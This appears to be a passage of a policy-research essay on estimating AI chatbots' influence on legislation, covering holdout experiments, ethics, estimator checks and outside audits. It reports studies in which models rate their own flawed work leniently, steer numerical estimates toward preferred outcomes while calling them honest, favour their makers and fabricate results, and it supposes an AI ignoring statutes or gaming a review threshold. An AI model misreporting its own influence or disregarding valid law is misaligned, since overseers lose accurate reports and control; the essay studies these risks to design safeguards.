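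The other way to get more data is to measure something earlier than enactment. If a clause appears in 20 per cent of drafts without the model's suggestion and 40 per cent with it, the formula gives a sample of about 80 drafts per group to detect that difference. Legislators' stated positions also provide more data, because every member has one. In Michigan, Daniel Bergan and Richard Cole randomly assigned state legislators to hear from constituents about a bill. Contact raised the probability that a legislator supported the bill by about 12 percentage points, according to the abstract quoted by Washington Monthly.

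These outcomes are weaker evidence of influence on enacted law because so much happens between them and enactment. A clause may be lost when its draft fails, and extra support makes no difference to a bill that already has a large majority. An estimator would again have to multiply a chain of guesses to get from wording or positions to the statute.

### When held-out offices use a rival

A holdout, like the bans and outages, measures only what one product adds beyond its substitutes. Suppose AI as a whole raises the enactment rate from 20 to 25 per cent, and four-fifths of the held-out offices switch to a rival model with the same effect. The held-out group's bills then pass 24 per cent of the time, so the measured effect is one point instead of five. The experiment also becomes much harder to run, because distinguishing 24 from 25 per cent requires about 29,000 bills per group.

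Hardt and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in theory. In one of their models, two companies that offer perfect substitutes can each have no performative power. In another, users divide evenly among several companies, so each company affects only its share, but if the companies act together, they have as much power as a monopoly.

To measure the influence of AI as a whole, all the main providers would have to withhold their models from the same offices at the same time. A legislature could do nearly as well by blocking every AI service on the devices of randomly chosen offices, although staff could still use AI on their own phones. Without one of these arrangements, a holdout can only inform a provider's decisions about its own model.

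### Experimenting on lawmakers

The main ethical objection is that randomising help to lawmakers is itself an intervention in lawmaking. If a company randomly withholds a research tool from a state senator with no staff for a session, her bill may fail as a result. If she keeps a model that offers arguments she didn't ask for, the bill may pass because of them. Either outcome affects everyone in the state. Political scientists face the same problem with experiments on voters. A flyer may do little harm to the person who receives it, but politics adds up many small actions into larger effects, as *Subjects' and Scholars' Views on the Ethics of Political Science Field Experiments* points out.

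*Making a Difference* (Slough, 2024) offers a way to judge the risk that an experiment will change the outcome of an election. The researcher estimates the most votes the experiment could change, compares this with the expected margin, and goes ahead only if the experiment looks unlikely to change the outcome. The change is measured against what would have happened without the experiment, so a provider that already offers its model to every office would be answerable for the effects of withholding it from some of them.

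Under this rule, if a bill in the 40-seat chamber has 30 supporters and each office affects only its own member's vote, the provider can hold out nine offices. The bill would still have the 21 votes it needs if all nine members changed their minds. If the bill has only 21 supporters, the provider can't safely hold out any. But an AI is most likely to change the result when a vote is close, so an experiment that avoids close votes will tend to find little influence on enactment.

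One reply is to ask legislators for their consent, as studies of the 2020 US election did with Facebook users. Desposato (2015), in *What Scholars and Citizens Think of Experimental Ethics*, argues that if subjects are fully informed and consenting, the size and impact of an experiment matter little. But the people a law binds are not subjects of the experiment and have not consented to it. A public vote of the legislature to join would be better than private consent from each office, since voters could then hold members responsible. Consent also affects the measurement, because an aide who knows that her chatbot may be arguing with her on purpose will probably discount what it tells her. Secrecy is not a good alternative, because draft research principles published by the American Political Science Association treat it as deception not to tell people that they are in a study.

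Public registration would require the provider to publish its design before the experiment starts, including which offices would have had the model anyway, which makes it harder to hide an unwelcome result. But registration does not guarantee that anyone thinks about the danger. Of the 129 registered election experiments that Slough classified, only two discussed the possibility of changing the overall outcome. APSA's *Principles and Guidance for Human Subjects Research* (2020) is meant to encourage that discussion, not to obstruct research.

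A provider could also keep the variation small, for instance by changing only how often the model mentions an exemption. This lowers the risk to any one bill but makes the effect harder to detect, since halving the effect roughly quadruples the number of observations needed.

The best argument for experimenting is that providers already change what legislators hear, without measuring the result. The two versions of GPT-4o in the UK study differed in persuasiveness by about three points, and OpenAI did not need a legislature's permission to replace one with the other. A provider about to release an update could choose by lottery which states get it a month early. No office would lose a tool it already had, and every office would soon have the same model. This would show only the effects of the update, and only on outcomes that can change within a month, such as the wording of drafts.

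## Why an AI may underestimate its own influence

An experiment that withholds one model from some offices shows almost no effect if those offices switch to a rival model, and a comparison of two states shows none if AI changed the law equally in both. An estimator can therefore report a very small influence without wanting any particular answer, but an AI or provider that wanted a small answer could report the same figure.

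Self-serving underestimation occurs when an AI reports less influence than it had, in a way that suits the AI or its provider, intentionally or not. It can come from gaps in the data, a method biased towards zero, a habit the model learned in training, or an interest in reporting a low figure.

### Four routes to the same number

Suppose AI raised a bill's chance of passing by 12 percentage points. (This number and those in the table are invented.)

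| Source of error | What happens | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| Gaps in the data | The logs cover half of the conversations that mattered, and the estimator counts only those | 6 points |
| A method that leans towards zero | The comparison state also had AI, which raised a similar bill's chance there by 6 points | 12 − 6 = 6 points |
| A trained habit | The model works out 12 points, then halves the figure because it "only provided information" | 6 points |
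| An interest in a low figure | The provider tries three comparison groups, which give 6, 12 and 15 points, and publishes the lowest | 6 points |

Nobody could tell from the figure alone how the estimator arrived at it. An honest estimator with incomplete logs could also arrive at 6 points, so that figure isn't proof of bad faith.

To tell these cases apart, a tester has to change a detail that should not affect the estimate, such as whose name is on the file. With a rival's name on the same file, the estimate will stay at 6 points if the cause is incomplete logs or an exposed comparison state, but it will rise to 12 if the model halves its own influence and not a rival's.

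This test can't detect every bias, because an interest in the result can also affect the data and the method. A provider that would rather not know can decline to keep logs. It can also choose a method that it knows is biased towards zero and apply it equally to every company. A model that has learned to describe all AI systems as mere tools would also pass, since it would understate its rivals' influence as much as its own.

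### How models rate what they have just done

There is good evidence that models judge their own actions leniently, at least in some settings. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, March 2026) describes an experiment that kept an action fixed and changed only where it appeared in the conversation. In the baseline, a user presented the action in a new conversation and asked the model to rate it. In the second format, the action appeared in the model's own previous reply, and the user then asked for a rating. In the third, the model produced the action and rated it in a single reply. The researchers define self-attribution bias as a model rating an action more favourably in either of the last two formats, which imply that the action was its own, than in the baseline.

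The paper tests models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5. (It counts ten models but lists eleven.) In some tasks, a model had to fix a software problem and rate the fix from 0 to 10 for correctness. In others, comments planted in the code led the model to write a security flaw, and it then had to rate the risk or decide whether to approve the change. Further tasks covered scam emails and leaking confidential documents.

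The bias appeared in every model, though not on every task. It mostly inflated the ratings of bad work, so the models became worse at telling good work from bad. In the comparison using GPT-5's software fixes, a working fix outranked a broken one about 99 per cent of the time in the baseline. That fell to 92 per cent when GPT-5 rated its previous reply, and to 89 per cent when it rated a fix in the same reply that contained it. In one setting, approval of a fix with a planted flaw became five times more likely. Claude Opus 4 sometimes scored the risk of disclosing confidential documents at 9 or 10 in the baseline, but at 0 when the disclosure appeared as its own act. Swings that large in the opposite direction were a fifth to a tenth as common.

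The effect was strongest for actions the model really had just generated. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's fixes in the same formats, it still ranked working fixes above broken ones 99 per cent of the time. Telling a model outright that it had written a piece of code made little difference, typically less than half a point. More reasoning didn't reliably help.

An estimator uses one of the biased formats if they ask a chatbot, at the end of its conversation with an aide, whether the chatbot's advice affected the bill. As an easy remedy, Khullar and colleagues suggest moving the transcript into a new conversation before asking for the rating.

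### Whether models know what shaped their answers

A model might correct its own bias if it could notice the bias. *Did the Model Use That?* (Zhou, Sang and colleagues, 2026) tested a simple version of this ability. The researchers asked trivia and similar questions along with a user's suggested answer, then asked each question four more times without the suggestion. They counted the suggestion as influential if the model had adopted it but gave the same answer at most once in the four repeats. The model also had to state what its answer had relied on.

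Nine of the eleven leading models acknowledged an influential suggestion in only 1 to 31 per cent of cases. GPT-5 mini did so in 71 per cent, but it also credited 65 per cent of the suggestions that had made no difference. GPT-5.5 acknowledged 55 per cent of the influential suggestions and credited 23 per cent of those that had made no difference. On a measure where guessing scores 0.50, none of the eleven scored above 0.66.

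Training helped a great deal. After Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned four smaller open models on their own answers, with each statement of reliance corrected to match the removal test, the models scored between 0.85 and 0.90. However, the correction requires knowing what the model would have said without the suggestion, which a researcher can find out by asking it again. Because nobody can rerun a legislature's decision this way, there are no such corrections for training a model to report its influence on statutes.

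Other research is more favourable to self-reports. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026), 18 models answered questions such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained their answers. Other models then predicted how each model would answer for a slightly different patient. Seeing the explanation eliminated 11 to 37 per cent of their prediction errors. A model's own explanation also helped more than one from another model that had given the same answer, even a stronger model. This is evidence against the view in the position paper *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) that language models lack access to the processes that generate their outputs. But 5 to 15 per cent of the explanations were so misleading that every predictor was wrong.

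Larger models may be better at recognising what would change their own outputs. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) reports that they more often identify a change to the input that would reverse their own prediction. But Mayne and colleagues found improvement with size in two families of open models and no clear trend among the commercial ones. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026), models learned a behaviour much earlier in training than they learned to describe it faithfully.

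All of this concerns the causes of the model's outputs, but estimating its influence on a statute requires knowing their effects. A chatbot with perfect self-knowledge would know why it recommended an exemption, but not whether the aide had already thought of one.

### Estimates that suit the model or its maker

In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing an AI's estimate of its own influence, because they asked models for numbers that nobody could easily check, such as the total number of black spots on all living giraffes. The user wanted the most accurate estimate but mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause otherwise. The threshold was the model's own median answer without the bet, so an unbiased model would land on the good side about half the time. Claude Opus 4.6,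 Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so about 90 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.6 about 58 per cent.

In one example, the good cause would benefit from an estimate below 40 million. The summary of Claude Opus 4.6's reasoning shows it starting at 54 million and revising to 52.6, 48, 41 and finally 36 million. Along the way it called 48 million its honest answer regardless of how the question was framed. Qwen models often admitted that they were aiming for the good cause. (The researchers developed most of the tasks on Claude models first, and warn against using the results as a ranking.)

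An AI may underestimate its influence if an estimate above some threshold would trigger a review of the AI. If it knows the threshold and thinks a review would be unfair or wasteful, it might revise its assumptions until the estimate falls below the threshold, then sincerely describe the result as its best estimate. Whoever commissions the estimate should therefore keep the threshold out of the prompt.

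Some models also favour the companies that made them. Betley and colleagues tested models with prompts in which a user thinking of investing in an AI company asked how likely the AI bubble was to pop. Claude models gave lower probabilities if the company was Anthropic. GPT models showed no such bias, and Gemini was slightly biased against Google.

In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) ran a larger, preregistered test. They had 21 models from seven companies discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies, and checked whether each company's models were easier on their maker than on the other companies. On a scale where 1 means total favouritism, xAI's models scored 0.15, DeepSeek's 0.08, Anthropic's 0.05 and OpenAI's 0.04. Models from Alibaba, Google and Meta showed no clear favouritism.

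Finke and Casper could not determine what caused the favouritism. A test can establish favouritism without showing that anyone intended it. A company might have deliberately trained its models to protect it, or done so by accident, for instance by training them on employees' writing. The models might also have formed the goal themselves.

None of these experiments tests an estimate of political influence, and it isn't obvious how their results would apply to one. A model can judge its own work kindly without judging it unimportant, and a model that overrates its advice might conclude that the advice must have persuaded the aide. A kind judgement makes the estimate smaller if the question describes influence as interference with a legislature, but could make it larger if the question describes influence as help for a user.

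### When a model overstates its importance

Some of the same studies found errors in the opposite direction. Khullar and colleagues had models rate the harm in fixed essays that the format presented as the models' own. Although the paper describes self-favouring shifts as more common, seven of the ten models in its ranking rated "their own" essays more harshly on average, by up to 2.4 points. GPT-5 mini credited most suggestions whether or not they mattered, so it might also credit itself with most of the statutes it had discussed.

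How a model rates its own ability could also distort its estimate of its influence. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, had five models compare answers to reading-comprehension questions. DeepSeek-V3 judged its own answer better in 73 per cent of cases, but its answer was actually better in 66 per cent. The weaker models underrated their own answers.

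An interested party can also gain from a high estimate of its influence, which a check only for low estimates would miss. A company that sells persuasion wants to appear influential, as the consultant behind the Southern California comment campaign did. An AI bound by law may gain from a high or a low estimate, depending on the statute. If a legislature adopts an exemption, the AI keeps its new freedom by reporting that it had no influence. If the legislature adopts a restriction, and the AI is allowed to disregard laws that it caused, it gains by claiming that it caused the restriction.

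### Checks on the estimator

The estimator should write down the method and the baseline before seeing any result. Betley and colleagues showed that preferences can influence a result when the rule for reading it is chosen late. They asked models to choose at random between two leisure activities and provided a clock that gave the time to the microsecond. GPT-5.5 used the clock every time, but often decided what the digits meant only after reading them. The correlation between its stated preferences and its supposedly random choices was 0.82 without any tool, 0.53 with the clock, and 0.14 with a coin-flip tool, which has an obvious rule.

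The estimator also has to set the rule for drawing a conclusion from its numbers. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) gave two coding agents the same data and asked whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. With a neutral prompt, Claude Code declared the hypothesis supported in 10 per cent of its runs. When prompted to look for supporting findings, it did so in 90 per cent, mainly because it left out the decision rule. Its estimates had hardly changed. A provider could similarly publish accurate numbers about its model's influence and still conclude that the influence was negligible.

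The next precaution is to hide whose influence the model is estimating by calling the systems A and B and removing the providers' names. Deleting the names is safer than asking the model to ignore them. In another of Betley and colleagues' experiments, coding agents graded answers labelled with different models' names, though a single model had written them all. The agents preferred answers labelled with the names of more capable models. Telling the agents to load only the columns suitable for a fair assessment removed the bias in Claude Code but not in Codex, while telling them to load only the questions and answers removed it in both.

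Hiding names works less well with transcripts than with tables of numbers, because the model may recognise its own advice in a transcript. Mahbub and Feng found that replacing two words of a model's answer with synonyms made the model less likely to prefer that answer when it was wrong. But the model's preference for its own wrong answers grew when they rewrote the competing answer in the model's style. The model seems to have chosen the answer it agreed with once it could no longer tell the two apart by style. An AI that favours an exemption would probably still recognise a transcript that recommends it, even if the transcript were reworded.

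A tester can then plant cases with a known effect in legislative records from before ChatGPT, which chatbots did not influence. The tester labels some states at random as exposed to AI, adds five provisions to each of their records, and asks the model to estimate the effect. If an ordinary program applying the agreed method finds three of the five, the method misses two. If the model applies the same method but reports only two, the model is responsible for the third missing provision. Comparing the two results separates the method's underestimate from one caused by the model's habits or interests, which can't be done from the model's final figure alone.

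Some of the files should contain no added provisions, to catch overstatement, and others should be too incomplete for any estimate. According to *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026), two coding agents correctly judged that they could not complete an analysis, but made up plausible results when the prompt pushed them to confirm a finding.

Planted cases contain only the kinds of influence that the tester thought of. A case with five added provisions, for example, does not cover a chatbot pointing a legislator to another state's law. The model may also behave better if it recognises a test. When Betley and colleagues added a note saying this was an evaluation to the giraffe prompt and similar prompts, the bias fell on average.

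For the fourth check, the tester makes two copies of each file, one that credits the advice to the model making the estimate and one that credits it to a rival. If the average estimate over several hundred files is 6 points under the model's own name and 9 under the rival's, the model favours itself by 3 points. The tester needs many files and repeated runs because a model can answer the same question differently each time. A stated name may be too weak a cue, as it was for Khullar and colleagues, so the tester should also present the same advice once as the model's previous reply and once as a document from the user. The gap doesn't measure accuracy, since both averages could be far too low.

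Finally, the estimator should report every reasonable specification, meaning each defensible combination of data, comparison group and statistical model. The choice of specification matters even without AI. On the immigration question, 73 teams of human researchers had earlier found effects ranging from strongly negative to strongly positive in identical data. Agents make it easy to try many specifications and publish only one. In Alizadeh and colleagues' experiment, Claude Code produced an average of 53 estimates per run and Codex 18.

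*Inference after coding agents* (2026) proposes detecting selective reporting by rerunning the agent on random subsets of the data and measuring how much more often it selects an analysis when the result looks favourable. According to the paper, an agent's own caution about selective reporting provides no statistical guarantee.

Many specifications can agree and still be wrong if they share a bias. Fifty comparisons with states that also used AI, for example, may produce similar estimates that are all too low. The set is informative only if it includes methods with different weaknesses, such as an experiment or an attempt to trace the text.

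### Letting the upper end decide

These checks will usually produce a range of estimates. In the earlier 40-seat example, if AI raised each undecided member's chance of voting yes by between one and ten percentage points, the probability that the bill would have failed without AI was between 3 and 20 per cent. Someone still has to decide whether a probability in that range justifies a review.

The answer depends on what each mistake costs. Let p be the probability that the AI's influence was real, in the sense that the statute would not exist without it. Suppose that missing a real influence costs nine times as much as a false alarm, and that a review always finds the truth. If a false alarm costs 1, the expected cost of doing nothing is 9p, and the expected cost of a review is 1 − p. Review is the cheaper choice when

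9p > 1 − p, or p > 1/10

If missing an influence is k times as bad as a false alarm, review is warranted when the probability of influence is above 1/(k + 1). For k = 9, the threshold is 10 per cent.

| Probability that the influence was real | Expected cost without review | Expected cost with review |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.27 | 0.97 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 20% | 1.80 | 0.80 |

A range of 3 to 20 per cent includes the threshold, so it cannot show whether a review is needed. Picking a midpoint doesn't help, because an estimator could decide the outcome by choosing which midpoint to use. The ordinary average of the two ends is 11.5 per cent, which is high enough to require a review. The geometric mean, a natural choice when the errors multiply, is 7.7 per cent, which is not.

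Under the upper-end rule, a review takes place whenever the top of the range exceeds the threshold, as 20 per cent does here. The main argument for the rule is that the known errors mostly push estimates down, so the true figure is more likely to be near the top than the range suggests. The rule also encourages the provider to keep good records, which can bring the upper end down, since poor records widen the range and lead to more reviews. In this example the rule also risks the smaller loss, because an unnecessary review at 3 per cent wastes 0.70, while failing to review at 20 per cent wastes 1.00.

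The rule can require too many reviews. For a single statute, the upper limit on the probability is often close to 100 per cent, because even perfect data on average effects are compatible with a wide range of probabilities. Almost every law that anyone had discussed with a chatbot would then qualify for review. Applying the rule only to laws that loosen constraints on AI would reduce the number, as would reviewing in stages. A brief check of the records takes little work, so a threshold of 10 per cent may suit it. A full inquiry with testimony takes far more, and if an unnecessary inquiry would be as bad as a missed influence, the threshold for starting one is 50 per cent. People should decide how bad each error is relative to the other before they see the estimate, for the same reason that they should fix the method first.

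### Obeying the law during a review

An AI that discounts valid law based on its own estimate would be dangerous, even if the estimate were honest. The upper-end rule would increase the danger, because an agent that used it to decide which laws to follow would disregard a statute even when there was at least a four-in-five chance that AI had no influence on it. The agent could also escape restrictions by overestimating its influence on them. If AI systems had spent months explaining the risks of automated deletion, and the legislature then required human approval, the agent could cite its own warnings as grounds for ignoring the requirement.

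An agent's estimate of its own influence should prompt a review by people, but the agent should follow the statute in force whatever the estimate is. The legislature can examine how the provision came about and then keep, amend or repeal it, and the provider can correct any slant in the model's advice. If the statute grants a new permission, the company that uses the agent could tell it to keep asking for approval until the review ends. That would break no law, but people should make the decision because the agent's estimate is itself under review.

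With this division of roles, an overestimate leads to little more than an unnecessary review, but an underestimate is as harmful as before. If a review depends on the AI's own estimate, it won't start when that estimate is too low.

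## Whether outside auditors must make the estimate

An outside auditor is the obvious remedy, because they lose nothing if a model turns out to have changed a law and so have less reason to distort the estimate. How well this works depends largely on who picks the auditor, who pays them, and what the company shares with them. Research on pollution audits and on social media gives good evidence about all three.

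### What an outsider adds, and what it lacks

Besides having less at stake, an outside auditor can combine records from several companies. In the earlier case where three providers' models all suggested the same clause, only someone with all three sets of logs could estimate what would have happened without any of the models and find that together they had changed the law. Competitors are unlikely to show one another their users' conversations, but they might each show them to an auditor.

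An outsider is also better placed to question legislators. A provider could ask an aide where a clause came from, but providers lobby on AI bills, and the aide might wonder what the company would do with the answer. An auditor could promise confidentiality and ask the bill's supporters and opponents the same questions, though it usually couldn't force anyone to reply.

One problem with relying on outside auditors alone is that they depend on the provider's log. If it contains no conversations about a bill, an auditor cannot tell whether nobody had any or the company failed to record them. An auditor that wants its contract renewed may also avoid asking. Since no team of people can read millions of transcripts, the auditor will probably use AI to read them. That model may share the bias it is meant to detect, as Claude may have when it scored bills for Decker's study of Congress. The auditor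 can reduce this risk by using models from several companies, running the tests for bias on each, and having people reread a random sample.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, has made its dirtier factories file a yearly pollution audit. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The safeguards looked strict. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for a false report. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year test of a different arrangement.

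Their sample was all 473 eligible plants in two regions, and a lottery put about half of them under new rules.

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees. Plants under the old rules paid about 24,000 on average, which was too little to cover proper measurements.
- Independent engineers returned unannounced to remeasure a random fifth of the readings.
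- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the engineers'.

The engineers also remeasured some plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors. For soot and dust, the auditors had reported 93 per cent of these plants as within the legal limit, but the engineers found 59 per cent above it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just under the limit. Across all pollutants, about 29 per cent of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance. The new rules cut these false readings by about 80 per cent.

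Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and the same firms reported more violations under the new ones. So the improvement did not come from finding more honest auditors. Duflo and colleagues cannot say how much each of the four changes contributed, because every plant in the new group got all four. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests the pay mattered.

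Pollution itself fell by 0.21 standard deviations on average, or by about 0.11 after capping the most extreme 1 per cent of readings. The worst polluters accounted for nearly all of the fall, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The regulator seldom used its harshest penalties on plants slightly over the limit, so those plants had little reason to clean up. An AI provider might similarly ignore an accurate audit that had no consequences.

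A legislature could easily copy the random assignment and the central fund, perhaps by charging every large provider a levy. Remeasurement is harder to copy, because nobody can rerun a vote without the AI the way an engineer can resample a chimney ten days later. A second team could still recheck the facts that go into the estimate, such as whether the aide or the model first proposed a clause. If an auditor falsified ten of these facts and the second team rechecked a random fifth of all of them, the chance of catching at least one falsification would be 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89 per cent.

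This would expose invented facts but not a badly chosen baseline. No one can mark an estimate right or wrong unless it is for a planted case with a known effect, so pay for accuracy would have to depend on those cases.

### The Facebook and Instagram election studies

Gujarat's engineers could take their own samples, but an auditor of a chatbot depends on the company for the data. Academics depended on Meta in the same way when they worked with it to study Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. The collaboration allowed experiments far larger than outsiders could have run alone. *The Effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 Election* drew on 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, a random subset of whom deactivated their accounts for six weeks. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* used still larger groups to test the removal of political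 ads, and found no detectable effect on polarisation, political knowledge or turnout. Joshua Tucker, who co-led the academics, later pointed out with Allen in *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025) that such experiments generally need the platform's collaboration, which platforms rarely give.

Meta paid for the research, but the academics took no money from the company and controlled the study design and the interpretation of the results. Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) describes the academics as having full operational and intellectual independence.

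The project also had an independent observer, Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, who sat in on 350 online meetings and conducted 41 interviews. He judged the studies rigorous and trustworthy, but called the arrangement "independence by permission" and did not think it should be a model for future work. He explained his reasons to Hendrix in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership* (2023).

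Meta could refuse a request on privacy or legal grounds, and it did not let the academics test new designs for the platforms. The academics never held the raw data on individual users, though they could check code and watch Meta's researchers run it on a shared screen. Former employees told Wagner that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer information. In one case Meta refused a team's request for data on who follows whom. After a journal accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher said the team could have used network data, since another team had some. Wagner could not tell whether this was concealment or a misunderstanding.

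An auditor of an AI provider could run into the same difficulty. If the auditor asked how many conversations mentioned a certain bill by number, the provider could truthfully give a small figure. The auditor might never learn that thousands of users had discussed the same exemption without naming the bill.

Meta also had some control over the order of the studies and their publicity. It suggested finishing the experiments first. Its researchers expected these to show the smallest effects, although they were also the quickest to analyse. When the first papers appeared, Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, presented them as further evidence that the platforms' key features alone did not cause harmful polarisation. *Science* objected to his reading, and Wagner agreed with the journal.

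A more serious dispute concerned an experiment in which some Facebook users saw posts in order of time instead of the order chosen by Facebook's algorithm. The study reported that untrustworthy content made up a 40.9 per cent smaller share of the algorithm's feed than of the time-ordered feed. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) reported that Meta had made 63 emergency changes to the algorithm around the election, which the study did not mention. Using another Meta dataset, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24 per cent from election day to early March 2021.

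If the emergency changes had lowered the algorithmic feed's share by 24 per cent throughout the experiment, the ordinary algorithm's advantage would have been roughly 22 per cent instead of 41 (1 − 0.591/0.76). The true correction is probably smaller, since only a little over half of the experiment came after election day. Bagchi and colleagues also defined untrustworthy content differently, and a surge in election misinformation may have hidden part of the changes' effect.

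The argument about independence continues. González-Bailón and Lazer (2025), in *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work*, strongly reject the charge that the research let industry partners control how variables were coded, but agree that companies have too much power over access to data. Their critics answer in *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* that relying on a platform's own classifiers makes findings hard to replicate, and that none of the original papers explicitly mentioned the emergency changes.

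The academics had registered their plans in advance, but Meta had no duty to register changes to its algorithm. An AI provider could cause the same problem if, during an audit, it told its model to stop volunteering arguments about policy. The auditor would then measure an unusually quiet model. Providers should therefore give auditors a dated list of every change to their models and standing instructions. It would also help to audit past periods, or to start without notice. (Gujarat's plants knew when their auditor was coming and could have run more cleanly that day.)

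### What auditors can demand now

Outsiders have some legal right to data in the EU, and that right has extended to a chatbot since 31 August 2026, when the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act. ChatGPT was the first AI chatbot to come under that law (Schumacher, 2026, *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under stricter rules*). Its search function has 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, above the threshold of 45 million. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties (European Commission, 2026, *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*).

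Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, describe two routes to data under Article 40 of the Act. Article 40(4) lets researchers vetted by a regulator request data to study "systemic risks". AlgorithmWatch is already using this route to investigate whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites. Article 40(12) lets unvetted researchers, including those at non-profits, obtain publicly accessible data from the service. The second route is of little use here because an aide's conversation with a chatbot is private.

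The systemic risks include negative effects on civic discourse and elections. A study of what ChatGPT tells voters about a ballot measure should qualify. Researchers studying whether ChatGPT changed a committee's draft would have to argue that lawmaking is part of civic discourse. No regulator has yet ruled on such a request to OpenAI, because the duties have not begun.

It is also unclear whether the right covers ordinary chat, because the designation rests on ChatGPT's search function and a chatbot can draft a clause without searching the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function may count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess, but they treat the question as open. But the Commission has shown that it will enforce the Act. Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA* describes how the Commission interpreted Article 40 in the case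 that led to a €120 million fine for X.

The Act also requires a yearly independent audit, but the company pays for it, as the factories did in Gujarat. The Act does, however, forbid fees that depend on the result.

Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in early July 2026, is the first American state law to require outside audits of AI developers, according to DLA Piper (2026). From 1 January 2028, a developer of leading models with revenue above $500 million in the previous year must hire an independent third party to check its compliance every year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains that only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law also has rules on auditors' access and on publishing the results, according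 to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

The audit would probably not cover influence on legislation. The Illinois law requires developers to write and follow plans for "catastrophic risk", and DLA Piper describes it as very similar to California's 2025 law. California's law uses that term for incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. A chatbot's help in narrowing a reporting duty would not meet that definition, even if the narrower duty later made such an incident more likely.

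California's governor signed two further bills on 9 September 2026. SB 813 establishes how independent organisations can verify that AI systems comply with state law, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, according to CIO Dive. An organisation can check whether a system complies with a law without asking whether the system helped to write it. An earlier version of SB 813 listed "malign persuasion" among the risks to cover, according to AI Law Wiki's *California SB 813 AI Safety Commission 2026* (2026), but that phrase would poorly describe a helpful answer to an aide who asks for a clause. The registry could be more useful, because a legislature would need a list of auditors to assign them by lot.

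In an essay of 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies and committed Anthropic to accepting them. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. These evaluators might see raw logs that Meta's academic partners never held. However, the promise was part of a proposal about the pace of AI development, so evaluators would need a company's agreement to do any work on legislation. The promise is also voluntary, and because a company could withdraw it, the evaluators would again be independent only by permission.

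None of these laws and promises clearly requires anyone to measure an AI's influence on legislation, or gives an auditor access to both the providers' logs and the legislature's drafts.

### Four ways to assign the work

| Who makes the estimate | Evidence available | Evidence missing | Stake in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI alone | One conversation, or the files someone supplies | Other conversations, and what the aide did next | It may gain or lose a permission |
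| The provider | All the logs it has kept | Rivals' logs, legislative drafts | Its reputation, and its lobbying on AI bills |
| An outside auditor | Whatever providers and legislators hand over | Whatever they withhold | The next contract, if the provider does the hiring |
| Several bodies, each with one task | Logs, drafts and interviews | Advice that nobody recorded | Each body has one, but none controls the whole estimate |

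An outside auditor should make the estimate when it will decide whether an AI may use a new permission. Other tasks are best left to whoever already holds the evidence or will have to answer for the decision. A provider, for example, is well placed to compare two versions of its own model. Using the AI alone is the cheapest option, and it could screen far more conversations than people can. This screening is useful for flagging statutes the AI may have influenced, but not for ruling out its influence.

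Each provider would keep its own logs, since gathering millions of political conversations in one place would create a new privacy risk. To guard against later editing, the provider could send the auditor a weekly digital fingerprint of the log, a short code that no longer matches if anyone changes an entry. The fingerprint cannot reveal conversations that the provider never logged, so the auditor could also hold test conversations about bills through ordinary accounts and check that they appear in the log. If the provider left out a tenth of conversations at random, the chance that 50 test conversations would all appear is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 per cent. The test fails if the provider can recognise the auditor's accounts.

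The legislature's drafting office, which in the US House is the Office of the Legislative Counsel, would hold the dated versions of each bill. Its lawyers work for members in confidence, so they should run the searches themselves and release a passage only with the member's consent.

Before the session begins, a panel would set the method, including the baseline, the kinds of law to examine and the threshold for a review. Both main parties could nominate members. Providers know their data best and should be able to comment, but not vote.

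The auditor would then compute the estimate, under the rules for assignment, payment and rechecking that worked in Gujarat. The auditor could use AI models, including the provider's own, if they pass the tests for bias.

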